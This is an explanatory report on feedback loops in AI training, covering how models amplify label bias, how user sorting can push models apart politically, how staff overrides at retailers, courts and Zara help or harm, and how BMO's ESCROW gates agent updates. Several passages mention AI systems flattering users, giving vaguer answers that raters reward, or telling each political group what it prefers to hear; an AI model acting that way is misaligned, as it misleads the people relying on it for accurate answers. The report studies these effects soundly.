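Suppose the bank's staff leave out the charge for cash withdrawals abroad in 20% of the answers they write, and an assistant trained on any set of answers leaves it out at most 2 percentage points more often than those answers do. If staff write half of the new examples in each round and the assistant writes the rest, the assistant's omission rate can't exceed 24%, however many rounds follow. The limit rises to 30% if staff write one in five, and there is no limit below 100% if they write none.

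Whether a model preserves the proportions in its training data depends partly on what it does when it is unsure. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of female health workers who could be either doctors or nurses, with two-thirds labelled as nurses. A model that always picks the more likely label will call every new one a nurse. If these new photographs double the size of the dataset, the share labelled as nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A model that assigns "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time keeps the share at 67%. But if the original labels were right, it will label only 56% of the new photographs correctly, compared with 67% for the first model. An operator that rewards only accuracy will therefore prefer the model that makes the dataset more biased.

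In one experiment, half the pictures in an image classifier's original data showed dogs. After about 90 rounds of adding new pictures, the classifier's share of "dog" answers had risen by only 0.8 percentage points when it labelled 80% of the new pictures itself, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Its accuracy improved in both cases because it had more data.

Another model, which described what people in photographs were doing, was much less stable. For activities that the data associated with women, 70% of the original labels were "female", but the first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new photographs, and to 95% when it labelled half. Fresh human labels did little to limit the increase because the model exaggerated the bias in whatever data it received.

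These results apply only partly to learning from ratings. Training on ratings is designed to make some answers more common than before, so it is not meant to be faithful. Taori and Hashimoto also assume that users don't choose which outputs enter the data, and that people keep labelling new examples as they always did. The second assumption fails if the bank's staff have started using the assistant's phrases in the answers they write.

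### How people learn a system's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) ran experiments with 1,401 participants to test whether people take on the biases of a system they work with.

In the main experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people chose "sad" slightly too often. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 judgements, then had 50 new people do the task, giving their own answer to each set before they saw the network's.

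| Who judged the faces | Share judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| Network trained on their answers | 65.3% |
| New group, before working with the network | 49.9% |
| New group, average while working with it | 56.3% |
| New group, last of six rounds with it | 61.4% |

The new participants answered first, so they could not have been copying the network's answers to the same faces and had instead learnt its tendency to choose "sad".

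The network exaggerated the bias because people's judgements were inconsistent. When the researchers gave it accurate labels, except for 3% switched to produce the same slight excess of "sad", its excess was also 3 percentage points. When they gave it random labels with the same excess, it classified every set as sad. A model that can't use the pictures to predict the labels is right most often if it always guesses the more common one, as with the doctors and nurses.

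People had been correcting the bias without help. The first group chose "sad" in 56.7% of its first round of trials and 51.9% of later ones. But the network learnt from the early answers as well as the later ones, and passed the bias on to people who had already lost it through practice. This resembles entrenchment at the bank, where an assistant trained on old call transcripts could pass an omission on to new staff after experienced staff had corrected it.

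The bias did not grow when people replaced the network. Participants who had studied the first group's answers chose "sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. Working with their answers did not significantly change the next group's judgements. People changed their answers 33% of the time when a network disagreed with them, compared with 11% when another person did. When the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's, participants still became more biased, but less so.

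### Accurate systems and better judgement

The same process can also make people more accurate. In another experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked participants to estimate what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. Working with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. In a longer follow-up with only the accurate algorithm, the error fell by 3.6 points. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised people's own estimates by about 2 points.

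This supports the optimists, because a customer who has learnt from accurate answers that the card fee is 3% is better able to object if a later version leaves it out. Accurate answers can therefore improve the feedback that helps keep later answers accurate. Unfortunately, participants did not notice when the influence was harmful. They said the accurate algorithm had affected them more than the biased one, although the two had affected them about equally. The bank therefore could not use customers' reports of how much its assistant influenced them to find out whether it was misleading them.

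Glickman and Sharot also tested a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. Of the pictures it made of financial managers, 85% showed white men. After seeing these pictures, participants chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32% before. Among participants who saw abstract patterns instead, the share fell slightly. The researchers repeated the experiment with small changes and found the same effect.

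*Beyond Isolation* (Von Felten, 2025) describes a then-unpublished study in which unbiased advice from a disease-screening tool improved users' judgement. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) cites hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system followed its racial preferences almost exactly. Mixing people with AI systems does not always make opinions more uniform. According to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), groups made up only of AI systems lost diversity when they repeatedly revised stories, while mixed groups balanced creativity and diversity better.

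Glickman and Sharot showed that a bias can pass from people to a network and then to other people, but they did not retrain the network on the second group's answers, and they do not know how long the effect lasts. Their participants judged faces in half a second, whereas a customer who reads about a bank fee can check it on a statement. The effect may be strongest where users cannot check the answer, for example when they ask whether a loan is wise.

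### Models whose users have different politics

A system can also change its future data without changing anyone's mind, if the people who dislike it leave. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, studied how this might make competing AI models more politically different. They describe a cycle in which people choose models that suit their politics, the models learn from those people, and the resulting differences attract more one-sided audiences.

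Some evidence suggests that people choose models this way. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 1,884 Americans compared four AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), 89% of liberals chose a left-leaning fact-checking bot and 64% of conservatives chose a right-leaning one. A system's answers can also affect whether people want to use it. Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025) quotes a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall in which Republicans became modestly more interested in using models that were instructed to be neutral.

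To test what the models would then learn, Törnberg and colleagues made two copies of each of three open models. Each model wrote eight possible answers to each of 500 questions from American opinion surveys. Simulated Democrats preferred the answer most popular among real Democrats to the least popular one, and simulated Republicans did the same with Republican opinion. One copy of each model learnt from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from the reverse.

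The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differed strongly. Over five training runs per model, the two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave different answers to an average of 40.9% of the questions, compared with 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. In all 15 runs, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

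The researchers did not train pairs of copies on the same audience for comparison, so some of the disagreement may be due to chance. The consistent political direction is better evidence that the audience mattered. With gentler training, the copies disagreed less, on only 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

### Opinions on topics outside the training

The copies could also come to differ on subjects the feedback never covered. Törnberg and colleagues removed one of four broad topics from the training questions and tested the copies only on that topic. They did this for each topic in turn: foreign policy; government and the media; economics and welfare; and culture, identity and immigration.

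The two Qwen copies still disagreed on an average of 39.8% of questions about the excluded topic, or 33.7% when the researchers worded the instructions differently. They also kept about two-thirds to four-fifths of the political gap they had shown after training on all four topics. The effect was less consistent in the other models. Mistral's copies differed in the expected political direction mainly on economics and welfare, and the direction of the differences between GPT-OSS's copies varied with topic and wording.

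The differences between models make it hard for an organisation to predict which other answers its feedback will change. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people's preference for agreement varies by topic, which suggests that results from political surveys may not apply to customer service.

### More raters and pooled feedback

Törnberg and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to test whether more feedback widens the gap. They kept the questions and the 90/10 audiences the same but increased the number of simulated users answering each question. The copies disagreed on 20.6% of new questions with 10 users per question, 26.9% with 20, and 32.9% with 50. More feedback therefore seemed to make the copies more different, even though the users' opinions had not become more extreme.

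They then tried pooling, in which both copies learn partly from the same general population. With 20 users per question, they replaced a growing share of each copy's own audience with users drawn from the population as a whole:

| Share of users drawn from the general population | New questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

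The researchers ran each condition only once, but both experiments included a condition with 20 users per question and no pooling, which gives an idea of how much chance matters. In that condition, the copies disagreed on 26.9% of questions in one experiment and 31.9% in the other, a difference of 5 points. Each increase in the number of users raised disagreement by only about 6 points, so the evidence that disagreement grows with more users is fairly weak. The 28-point fall under full pooling is much harder to attribute to chance.

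Pooling ratings makes models more alike, but it does not bring them closer to an organisation's objective. Suppose the bank runs one assistant for students and another for pensioners. If students like jokes and pensioners don't, pooling their ratings will limit how much the two assistants diverge. If both groups prefer vague answers about fees, both assistants will still become vaguer. Pooling could also remove a difference that the bank wants, such as a fuller explanation of overdrafts for students.

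Törnberg and colleagues note that an operator who pools opinions into a common target must also choose which groups to include and when to protect a minority's views from the majority's. Pooling within one company may have little effect if competing companies attract different audiences.

A single shared model can also give different groups different answers. The researchers trained one copy of each model on balanced feedback that included each user's party. In these single training runs, Mistral gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19 to 24% of new questions, while Qwen did so for only 3 to 4%. A company could therefore pool all its feedback and still tell each group what it prefers to hear, if the model can identify which group a user belongs to.

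### A simulation of the whole cycle

To see what happens when people keep choosing models and the models keep learning from them, Törnberg and colleagues ran a computer simulation with 5,000 users and four models. Each user and model has a political position between −1 (left) and 1 (right). In each round, users tend to choose a model close to their own position. The model at position z then moves according to

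new z = z + η(f − z) − λz

Here f is the average feedback from the model's current users, η is how strongly the model responds to it, and λ is how strongly the developer pulls the model back towards neutral. In the main simulation η was 0.05 and λ was 0.01.

Suppose a neutral model has an audience that is 90% right-leaning, with average feedback of 0.32. The model moves to 0.016 in the first round. With a fixed audience, it would eventually settle at about 0.27, or at 0.16 with a stronger pull (λ = 0.05). In the simulation, however, a model that has moved to the right attracts more right-leaning users, whose feedback moves it further.

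Small initial political differences between the models usually grew, and the models mostly kept their original order from left to right. Randomly reassigning feedback among the models removed most of this divergence, even though users still chose models by their politics. Giving every model the same pooled feedback had a similar effect.

The main simulation assumed that users cared a great deal about political fit, near the top of the range the earlier experiment supported. Across the plausible range, the differences between models grew in some simulations but not others. Törnberg and colleagues therefore do not predict that commercial models will split along party lines. They also haven't tested whether real people would notice the differences their training produced and switch models because of them. The 90/10 audiences were deliberately extreme, and the simulated users all followed their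 party's most popular answer, although real voters often don't.

### Evidence from products in use

Parts of these loops have appeared in real products. ChatGPT's goblin habit passed to later models when earlier outputs were reused as training data, which completed a loop, though one that didn't involve users' ratings. People were also more likely to return to the flattering version of GPT-4o, which is evidence that a system's answers affect who keeps using it. But OpenAI has not published a comparison showing that the people who stayed gave different feedback from those who left, or that any such difference changed the next model.

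The closest study of a full loop in ordinary use is *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worry that people treat a chatbot's opinion as independent when it partly reflects what the chatbot learnt from users. If so, users count their own views twice, become more confident, and pass that confidence back to the chatbot.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 users and one chatbot try to estimate some quantity. The chatbot gives each user's opinion a weight λ₁ relative to its own, and each user gives the chatbot's opinion a weight λ₂. The group is certain to settle on a false answer if

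(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

With 100 users, this happens once both weights exceed 0.1, a condition that seems easy to meet. But this assumes the chatbot gives each user a fixed weight, however many users there are. If it averages their opinions instead, each of the 100 gets a weight of 0.01, and the group goes wrong only if users trust the chatbot more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

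They looked for signs of such a loop in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' own messages. By their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards after each of three switches to a newer version of a model. When they followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six of their measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

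Over the whole period, however, variety in messages about these subjects fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5. The researchers call their evidence early-stage and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version might change what people write about because it is better at different tasks, even if it has learnt nothing from their earlier conversations. Messages can also become less varied without becoming more biased. For example, the bank's customers would ask more similar questions about the fee if they all learnt the correct amount.

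## Whether staff corrections serve the organisation's goals

A bank's customers have no reason to care about its lending policy, but the bank pays its loan officers to apply that policy. An organisation worried about skew in customer feedback might therefore use corrections from its staff instead. Whether this works depends on why staff overrule the system. They may know something that isn't in the system's data, or they may be following habits and preferences that the organisation doesn't share.

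The best evidence comes from retailers and courts, which record what a system recommended, what a person did instead and the outcome. These studies cover systems that forecast demand, set prices or score risk, not chatbots.

### What car-parts buyers knew

A US chain of car-parts shops used software to forecast local demand for each part and flag poor sellers for removal. The company's buyers, who choose what the shops stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, tested whether the buyers were right. The company followed the buyers' overrides in some randomly chosen shops and ignored them in others. The trial lasted 12 months and involved more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*.

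The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market. The net result was negative because most car parts are mature or declining products.

The buyers probably did better on new products because they could get information that the software lacked. A new part has no sales history to forecast from, but manufacturers see demand for it before independent shops do, because owners of cars under warranty usually get parts through dealers, who buy them from the manufacturer. The buyers told the researchers that they often discussed this demand with suppliers. However, they also overrode the software on older products, where its data were a better guide than their instincts.

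In a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, buyers could change the demand forecast, but an algorithm still decided what to stock. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that this raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with full automation. The result may have been better than in the earlier experiment because buyers contributed what they knew and left the stocking decision to the software, but the two experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison can't prove this.

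The benefit was very uneven. In the experiment, which covered 17,476 products and 24 buyers, 97% of the net gain came from the fifth of products with the highest total margins in the previous year. The buyers' changes reduced profit on some less valuable products. They also cut the average squared forecast error for new products from 5.98 to 2.35, but left it almost unchanged for established ones.

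### When a correction adds more noise than knowledge

Kesavan and colleagues also worked out when a person's adjustment makes a forecast less noisy. Let ε be the error in the software's forecast and η the amount the buyer adds to it. The variance of the new error is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η)

Any adjustment adds its own variance, so it helps only if it offsets the software's errors by enough to outweigh that variance. This requires cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η), where ε is the software's error and η is the adjustment.

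Suppose the software forecasts ten sales too many in one shop and ten too few in another. A buyer who moves each forecast by six in the right direction reduces both errors to four, but one who moves each by 25 in the right direction leaves errors of 15, which is worse than making no change. People with real knowledge can therefore still make a system less accurate. In the experiment, the buyers' changes added 2,361 to the variance but removed 4,130 by offsetting the software's errors, so the forecasts improved.

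Staff adjustments often fail to bring such improvements. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products. Downward adjustments usually helped, especially large ones, but upward adjustments were more likely to make a forecast worse. If staff tend to overestimate sales, a system that learnt from all their adjustments would overestimate them too.

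### Bail judges who overruled an algorithm

Vague goals can't explain all poor overrides, because some people with a clear legal objective also make them. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. By law, these judges had to release most defendants before trial while minimising misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention, but the judge made the final decision.

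A strict judge usually sees less misconduct than a lenient one because fewer people are free to commit it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70 of 100 defendants, for example, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the judge had instead released the 70 with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those 70 would have been people the judge had detained, and nobody could observe what they would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the results of more lenient judges with similar defendants. Without that estimate, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumptions made about detained defendants.

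The researchers estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had chosen at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The two groups of judges had similar experience, politics and demographics, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The groups also overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a court could not have identified the better judges by counting overrides.

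The difference seems to come from how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They were also more easily swayed by dramatic events. After hearing a case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable change in misconduct.

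Angelova and colleagues call this evidence about the judges' reasoning suggestive. Some judges may also have pursued aims that the law did not allow, which would make them look less skilled than they were. But the results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants.

The study gives the bank reason not to treat all loan officers' overrides as equally good examples. If most officers resembled these judges, a system trained on all their overrides would mostly learn from mistakes.

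### Price cuts at Zalando

A company may be able to identify some bad overrides before they take effect. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments with around 700,000 products at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer.

Zalando's algorithm sets discounts separately for each country to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Category managers, who specialise in products such as men's outdoor sportswear, can replace its discount with a larger one. They may have noticed a trend that the data don't yet show. But they must watch so many products that they choose the same discount for every country, even where customers would pay more.

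The smaller experiment covered 32,897 products in 12 countries. For each override, the researchers used Zalando's forecasts to compare the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the algorithm's price. They then randomly blocked some of the worst-ranked half of overrides for 15 days, without telling the managers. Blocking them raised prices by about 30% and reduced sales by 65%, but increased profit by 237%.

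The larger experiment covered about 650,000 products in eight countries and ran for 13 days. This time the researchers blocked both good and bad overrides in the test group. Where managers tried to change the price, blocking the change cut revenue by 38% overall and had no clear overall effect on profit. Blocking overrides in the better half of the ranking reduced profit, while blocking those in the worse half seemed to increase it, although that increase was not statistically significant.

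Zalando could therefore use the forecasts to filter overrides, keeping much of what its managers knew while rejecting some of their worst decisions. But two weeks is a short time to judge a discount, since a manager may want to clear stock before the end of the season. The large fall in revenue also matters to a company with a revenue target. A manager whose override looks bad for profit may have been trying to meet another of the company's goals.

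### What Zara's managers were trying to achieve

At Zara, the Spanish fashion chain, the company and its managers had different ideas of a successful clearance sale. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) used records from seven sales to find out why managers overrode a pricing system and what changed their behaviour.

A clearance sale lasts about 10 to 12 weeks, and each country has one manager who usually changes the prices every week. Before Zara had the system, managers worked from reports that gave each product group's stock, recent sales and how long the stock would last at that rate. They cut prices if the stock would outlast the sale. They also cut prices to bring two groups to the same price, because Zara's rules then required the groups' prices to change together, which left fewer prices to set. Most managers aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock.

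The new system instead looked for the prices that would bring in the most revenue, even if some clothes remained unsold. Suppose a shop has 100 coats left and can sell 70 at €50 or all 100 at €30. Clearing the stock brings in €3,000, but the higher price brings in €3,500.

Zara's price-recommendation system increased clearance revenue by 5.8% in a 2008 pilot in two countries. Zara expected managers to follow it willingly, especially as their bonuses rose with revenue. But in the winter 2010 sale, managers accepted only 61.0% of its recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops, and 46.4% in countries where franchise companies ran them. Most overrides cut prices further than the system recommended. The median recommendation was no change in price, while the median decision was a cut of about 20%.

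The pattern of overrides suggests that managers were still trying to clear stock. The longer a group's stock was likely to last, the more often managers overrode the system and the further they departed from its price. In countries where Zara owned the shops, they also overrode it more when they had more prices to set.

The system's design may have helped the old habit persist. Its screen copied the earlier reports, so stock and sales figures remained prominent while the revenue measure was missing. If Zara had retrained the system to imitate its managers' decisions, it would probably have learnt to sell clothes too cheaply. This would have entrenched an old bias even though the managers worked for the company and had a financial reason to share its goal.

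### Two changes to the managers' screen

In summer 2011, Zara tried to redirect its managers by also showing them the measure that the system was maximising, which was clearance revenue as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at regular prices. This had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the system's recommendations.

In summer 2012 Zara began also showing managers their own score for the same week and product group a year earlier. A manager may not know whether a score of 42 is good, but can tell that revenue is behind if last year's score was 47. After this change, the rate at which franchise managers followed the system rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the rate for managers of Zara's own shops.

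Adherence rose most among the franchise managers who had previously adhered least. It rose by 15.3 points in the lowest quarter and 5.5 points in the next, did not change in the third, and fell by 4.7 points in the highest. Some of this pattern may be due to chance, because people with unusually high or low results in one period tend to be closer to average in the next. This would not explain the rise in the overall average.

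Zara changed the screen for everyone at once, so this was not a randomised experiment. The researchers used managers of Zara's own shops for comparison because the changes were aimed mainly at franchises. But those managers had helped to improve the screen and may have responded to it too. If they did, the estimate of 9.5 points is too low. The revenue measure also improved between 2010 and 2013, though we can't tell from the study how much of this was due to the new screen.

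This study provides some of the best field evidence that aligning people's guidance with the organisation's objective reduces bias. It doesn't show that alignment prevents bias, since average adherence stayed below 70%. Adherence is also only a proxy for reduced bias, because Zara wanted fewer overrides from managers focused on stock but still needed those based on local knowledge, and the study doesn't show which kind decreased.

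### Pressure from outside and from above

Closer scrutiny can change staff's decisions without making them noticeably more accurate, so it may not help staff serve the organisation's goals. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examined bail judges under scrutiny from competitive elections. Just before an election, these judges were much more likely to follow the algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants, but misconduct hardly changed. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

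People may also accept a recommendation because it protects them from blame. In a natural experiment, Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail decisions made with and without algorithmic advice. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases, apparently because judges could expect less blame if things went wrong. An operator that treats every accepted recommendation as approval could therefore train the system on the system's own advice.

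Colleagues and business partners can also influence overrides. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a large retailer where managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding a model when there was little historical data or much uncertainty. Their overrides could do harm, however, when people with different incentives pressured the managers. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* suggests limiting these people's influence or changing their incentives, for example by selling goods on consignment, where the supplier is paid only for what sells. At the bank, a loan officer whose branch manager has a lending target may approve applicants whom neither the officer nor the bank's policy would otherwise favour.

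### Instructions for people who rate AI systems

Zara's managers were setting prices, so their response to a new screen may not carry over to people who rate chatbot answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared rating datasets but could not isolate the effect of instructions.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) comes closer. In its experiments, people compared sequences of actions by an agent rather than chatbot answers. The researchers kept the underlying reward fixed and changed how they trained the raters and how they asked for preferences. These changes systematically altered which sequences the raters said they preferred.

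This suggests the bank could influence what its raters reward by showing them the fee table or changing the question. But the experiments did not test whether raters would stop rewarding flattery or reassurance. The same methods could also teach raters to apply a bad criterion more consistently.

People who know that a system will learn from their ratings may also change those ratings to influence what it learns. The paper cites earlier work in which annotators sometimes went against their own judgement to teach a system the norms they thought it should have. A loan officer who thinks the scoring system is too strict might likewise approve a doubtful applicant to make the system more lenient. The operator would then be wrong to read the override as the officer's judgement of that applicant.

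Some raters may have no stable view for instructions to guide. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found in two datasets that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The result can therefore depend substantially on whose judgements the operator keeps, although the remaining raters weren't necessarily right.

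In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped raters' recorded preferences, and the raters did not notice. Reward models learned the resulting errors, but the usual quality measures did not visibly change. Among other remedies, the paper recommends asking raters to state their criteria before they choose. At the bank, an officer could record "income has risen since the application" before approving a loan, so that the bank could check this later.

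### What a system learns from an override

Studies of overrides usually measure people's decisions and the results. Few follow a system after its operator has retrained it on the overrides, so most show how good the overrides are as training data but not what the system would learn from them.

Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer, in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, come closest to testing this. They built a model of each salesperson at an aluminium retailer from that person's past prices, then showed salespeople their own model's price as they prepared quotes. Profit rose, even though the models lacked the salespeople's private information about customers. The models applied each person's pricing policy more consistently than the person did.

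Learning from staff can therefore remove some human error, but a model of this kind averages out only the errors that vary. If a salesperson always gives friends a discount, and the model can recognise similar customers, it will learn to give those customers a discount too.

Private knowledge and personal bias are hard to tell apart because both lead people to depart from the system's advice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) illustrates this with a company whose managers hire staff. A manager may learn something useful in an interview, or may prefer applicants who are easy to get along with. The company sees whom the manager hired but may never learn why.

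McLaughlin and Spiess propose designing recommendations around the mistakes people make. In an online experiment, participants made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with help from different algorithms. The most successful algorithm was built on the assumption that people would follow its advice only when unsure. Participants who used it did better than people without help and than any of the algorithms alone. To design such a system, a company needs to know both what people decided in the past and how those decisions turned out.

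Overrides also affect which outcomes the company can observe. Suppose a pricing system recommends €120 a night for a holiday flat, but the owner charges €100 and a guest books it. The booking shows that someone would pay €100, but not whether anyone would have paid €120. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) examines how to attribute the result when a person has overridden the recommendation. It proves that such a system can start from historical prices without a statistical correction, as long as people's rule for approving recommendations stays the same. That condition would fail if owners came to trust the system more.

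Overrides can still help an algorithm learn despite these gaps. An owner who tries an unusual price can reveal demand that the algorithm would not have found. Charles River Associates, a consultancy, summarises an analysis in which early overrides helped by improving what a pricing algorithm learnt, while later ones helped most when they corrected its errors. People and the algorithm together could do better than either alone, but only if people's judgement differed enough from the algorithm's to improve its learning and was not too biased.

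### Weighting overrides by their results

The bank could use repayments to learn which overrides to trust. Suppose its system recommends rejecting 200 applicants, but loan officers approve them all. Of these applicants, 100 had shown the officer a contract for a new, better-paid job, and the other 100 knew the officer socially. Of those with new contracts, 95 repay, compared with 80 of the acquaintances.

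Assume that one default costs the bank as much as nine repaid loans earn, so lending is worthwhile only if more than 90% of borrowers repay. If the bank trains the system to copy overrides, each approval counts as one good example. If it weights them by their results, a repaid loan counts as +1 and a default as −9:

| Reason for the override | Approved | Repaid | Total when copying overrides | Total when weighting by results |
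|---|---|---|---|---|
| New job contract | 100 | 95 | +100 | 95 − 45 = +50 |
| Officer knew the applicant | 100 | 80 | +100 | 80 − 180 = −100 |

A system trained to copy staff corrections learns to treat a new contract and friendship with an officer as equally good reasons for approval. Weighting the corrections by their results instead trains it to approve people with new contracts and to disregard the friendship.

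This works only if the bank records the reasons in a form the system can use. If the contract isn't in the data, the system may wrongly learn from the officers' correct approvals to approve applicants of the same age and income who have no new job. The bank would also have to wait for repayments, and by then economic conditions may have changed.

Overrides in the other direction are harder to judge, because the bank would again have to lend to some rejected applicants at random. Suppose an officer rejects 100 applicants whom the system would have accepted, and the bank lends to 20 of them. If 19 repaid, the officer's rejections would look too cautious. But even if the true repayment rate were only 85%, at least 19 of the 20 would repay about 18% of the time, so the bank would need a larger sample before retraining the system to ignore that officer's rejections.

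## Whether tests before each update stop drift

An organisation may not need to know which users and employees to trust if it can reject every update that makes the system worse. The invented bank could let its assistant learn from anyone's feedback but release a new version only if it passed an update gate, a set of tests based on the bank's policy. Ratings that favour vague answers would do less harm, because a version that stopped stating the 3% card fee would fail the tests.

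### How BMO tests changes to its document checker

*ESCROW* (Shu, Dan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that BMO, a Canadian bank, uses to check the financial documents people submit with mortgage applications. Updates rewrite the agent's instructions, a library of more than 100 written procedures based on 78 policy documents. The language model behind the agent never changes.

The feedback includes reviewers' notes and overrides, automated checks of the agent's work, and policy changes. In one example, the agent had worked out an employee's base pay by multiplying the hourly rate by the hours, when it should have copied the figure printed on the payslip. An update then works like this:

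1. A language model turns each piece of feedback into a test case, which describes the fault and gives the expected result.
2. Several copies of a language model each study a different batch of cases and propose changes to the procedures. The system drops any change that fewer than 40% of them proposed.
3. A language model rewrites the affected procedures. It also sees some cases that earlier updates had solved, so that it doesn't undo those fixes.
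4. The agent tries the new procedures on the current cases and on a sample of solved cases from earlier rounds, half as many as the current ones.
5. The system rejects the new version if any category of case falls below its floor. It compares the remaining versions on accuracy and cost, and in these experiments chose the most accurate.

The three categories are routine cases, cases where the agent had given answers that the documents didn't support, and unusual cases that the policy doesn't explicitly cover. For each category c, the new version must satisfy

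new pass rate in c ≥ (1 − ε) × starting pass rate in c

The tolerance ε is normally 5%, so a category that starts at 80% must stay at or above 76%. Suppose all three categories start at 80%, and a new version scores 95%, 90% and 70%. The average rises to 85%, but the gate rejects the new version because the third category is below 76%.

### How much the gate contributed

Shu and colleagues tested the system on 210 real cases that it had not used for its updates. The agent passed a case if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

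| How BMO produced the procedures | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| A language model converted the policies | 0.233 |
| Experts then edited them | 0.600 |
| One update using all the feedback at once | 0.657 |
| AutoSkill, the best rival system | 0.710 |
| ESCROW | 0.800 |

ESCROW passed 28 cases that AutoSkill failed and failed 9 that AutoSkill passed. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the two were equally good. ESCROW's lead was larger, at 14.4 percentage points, when the agent had only one attempt. ESCROW tied with a competing method on one small public test of customer-service agents and passed one more case than it on another.

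These results are good evidence that staff feedback can improve an agent, but they don't isolate the effect of the gate, because ESCROW also differs from its rivals in how it proposes changes. Shu and colleagues examined the gate in smaller runs, each using feedback from 40 cases. With the usual 5% tolerance, the gate rejected 4 of 9 candidates, each of which had a good overall score but a loss in one category. The final version scored 0.762 on the 210 unseen cases. A run with no gate reached 0.743, or four fewer cases, and one that allowed no loss reached 0.748. With one run of each kind, differences this small could easily be chance. The version chosen without a gate was also no more than about 3 points worse in any category.

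### What happened to old fixes

A second experiment tested whether later updates undid earlier ones. Shu and colleagues replayed four successive 15-day periods of feedback, with 210 cases in each. One copy of the system kept a memory of the cases it had solved, and the other did not. Both copies still used the gate.

| Cases tested | With memory, round 1 | With memory, round 4 | No memory, round 1 | No memory, round 4 |
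|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round's cases | 0.848 | 0.852 | 0.857 | 0.843 |
| All cases so far | 0.848 | 0.838 | 0.857 | 0.700 |
| Unseen cases | 0.800 | 0.833 | 0.786 | 0.800 |

Without the memory, the pass rate on all cases so far fell from 85.7% to 70.0%. That average includes the latest round, on which the system still did well. On cases from the first three rounds alone, it passed about 65%, compared with 83% for the copy with the memory.

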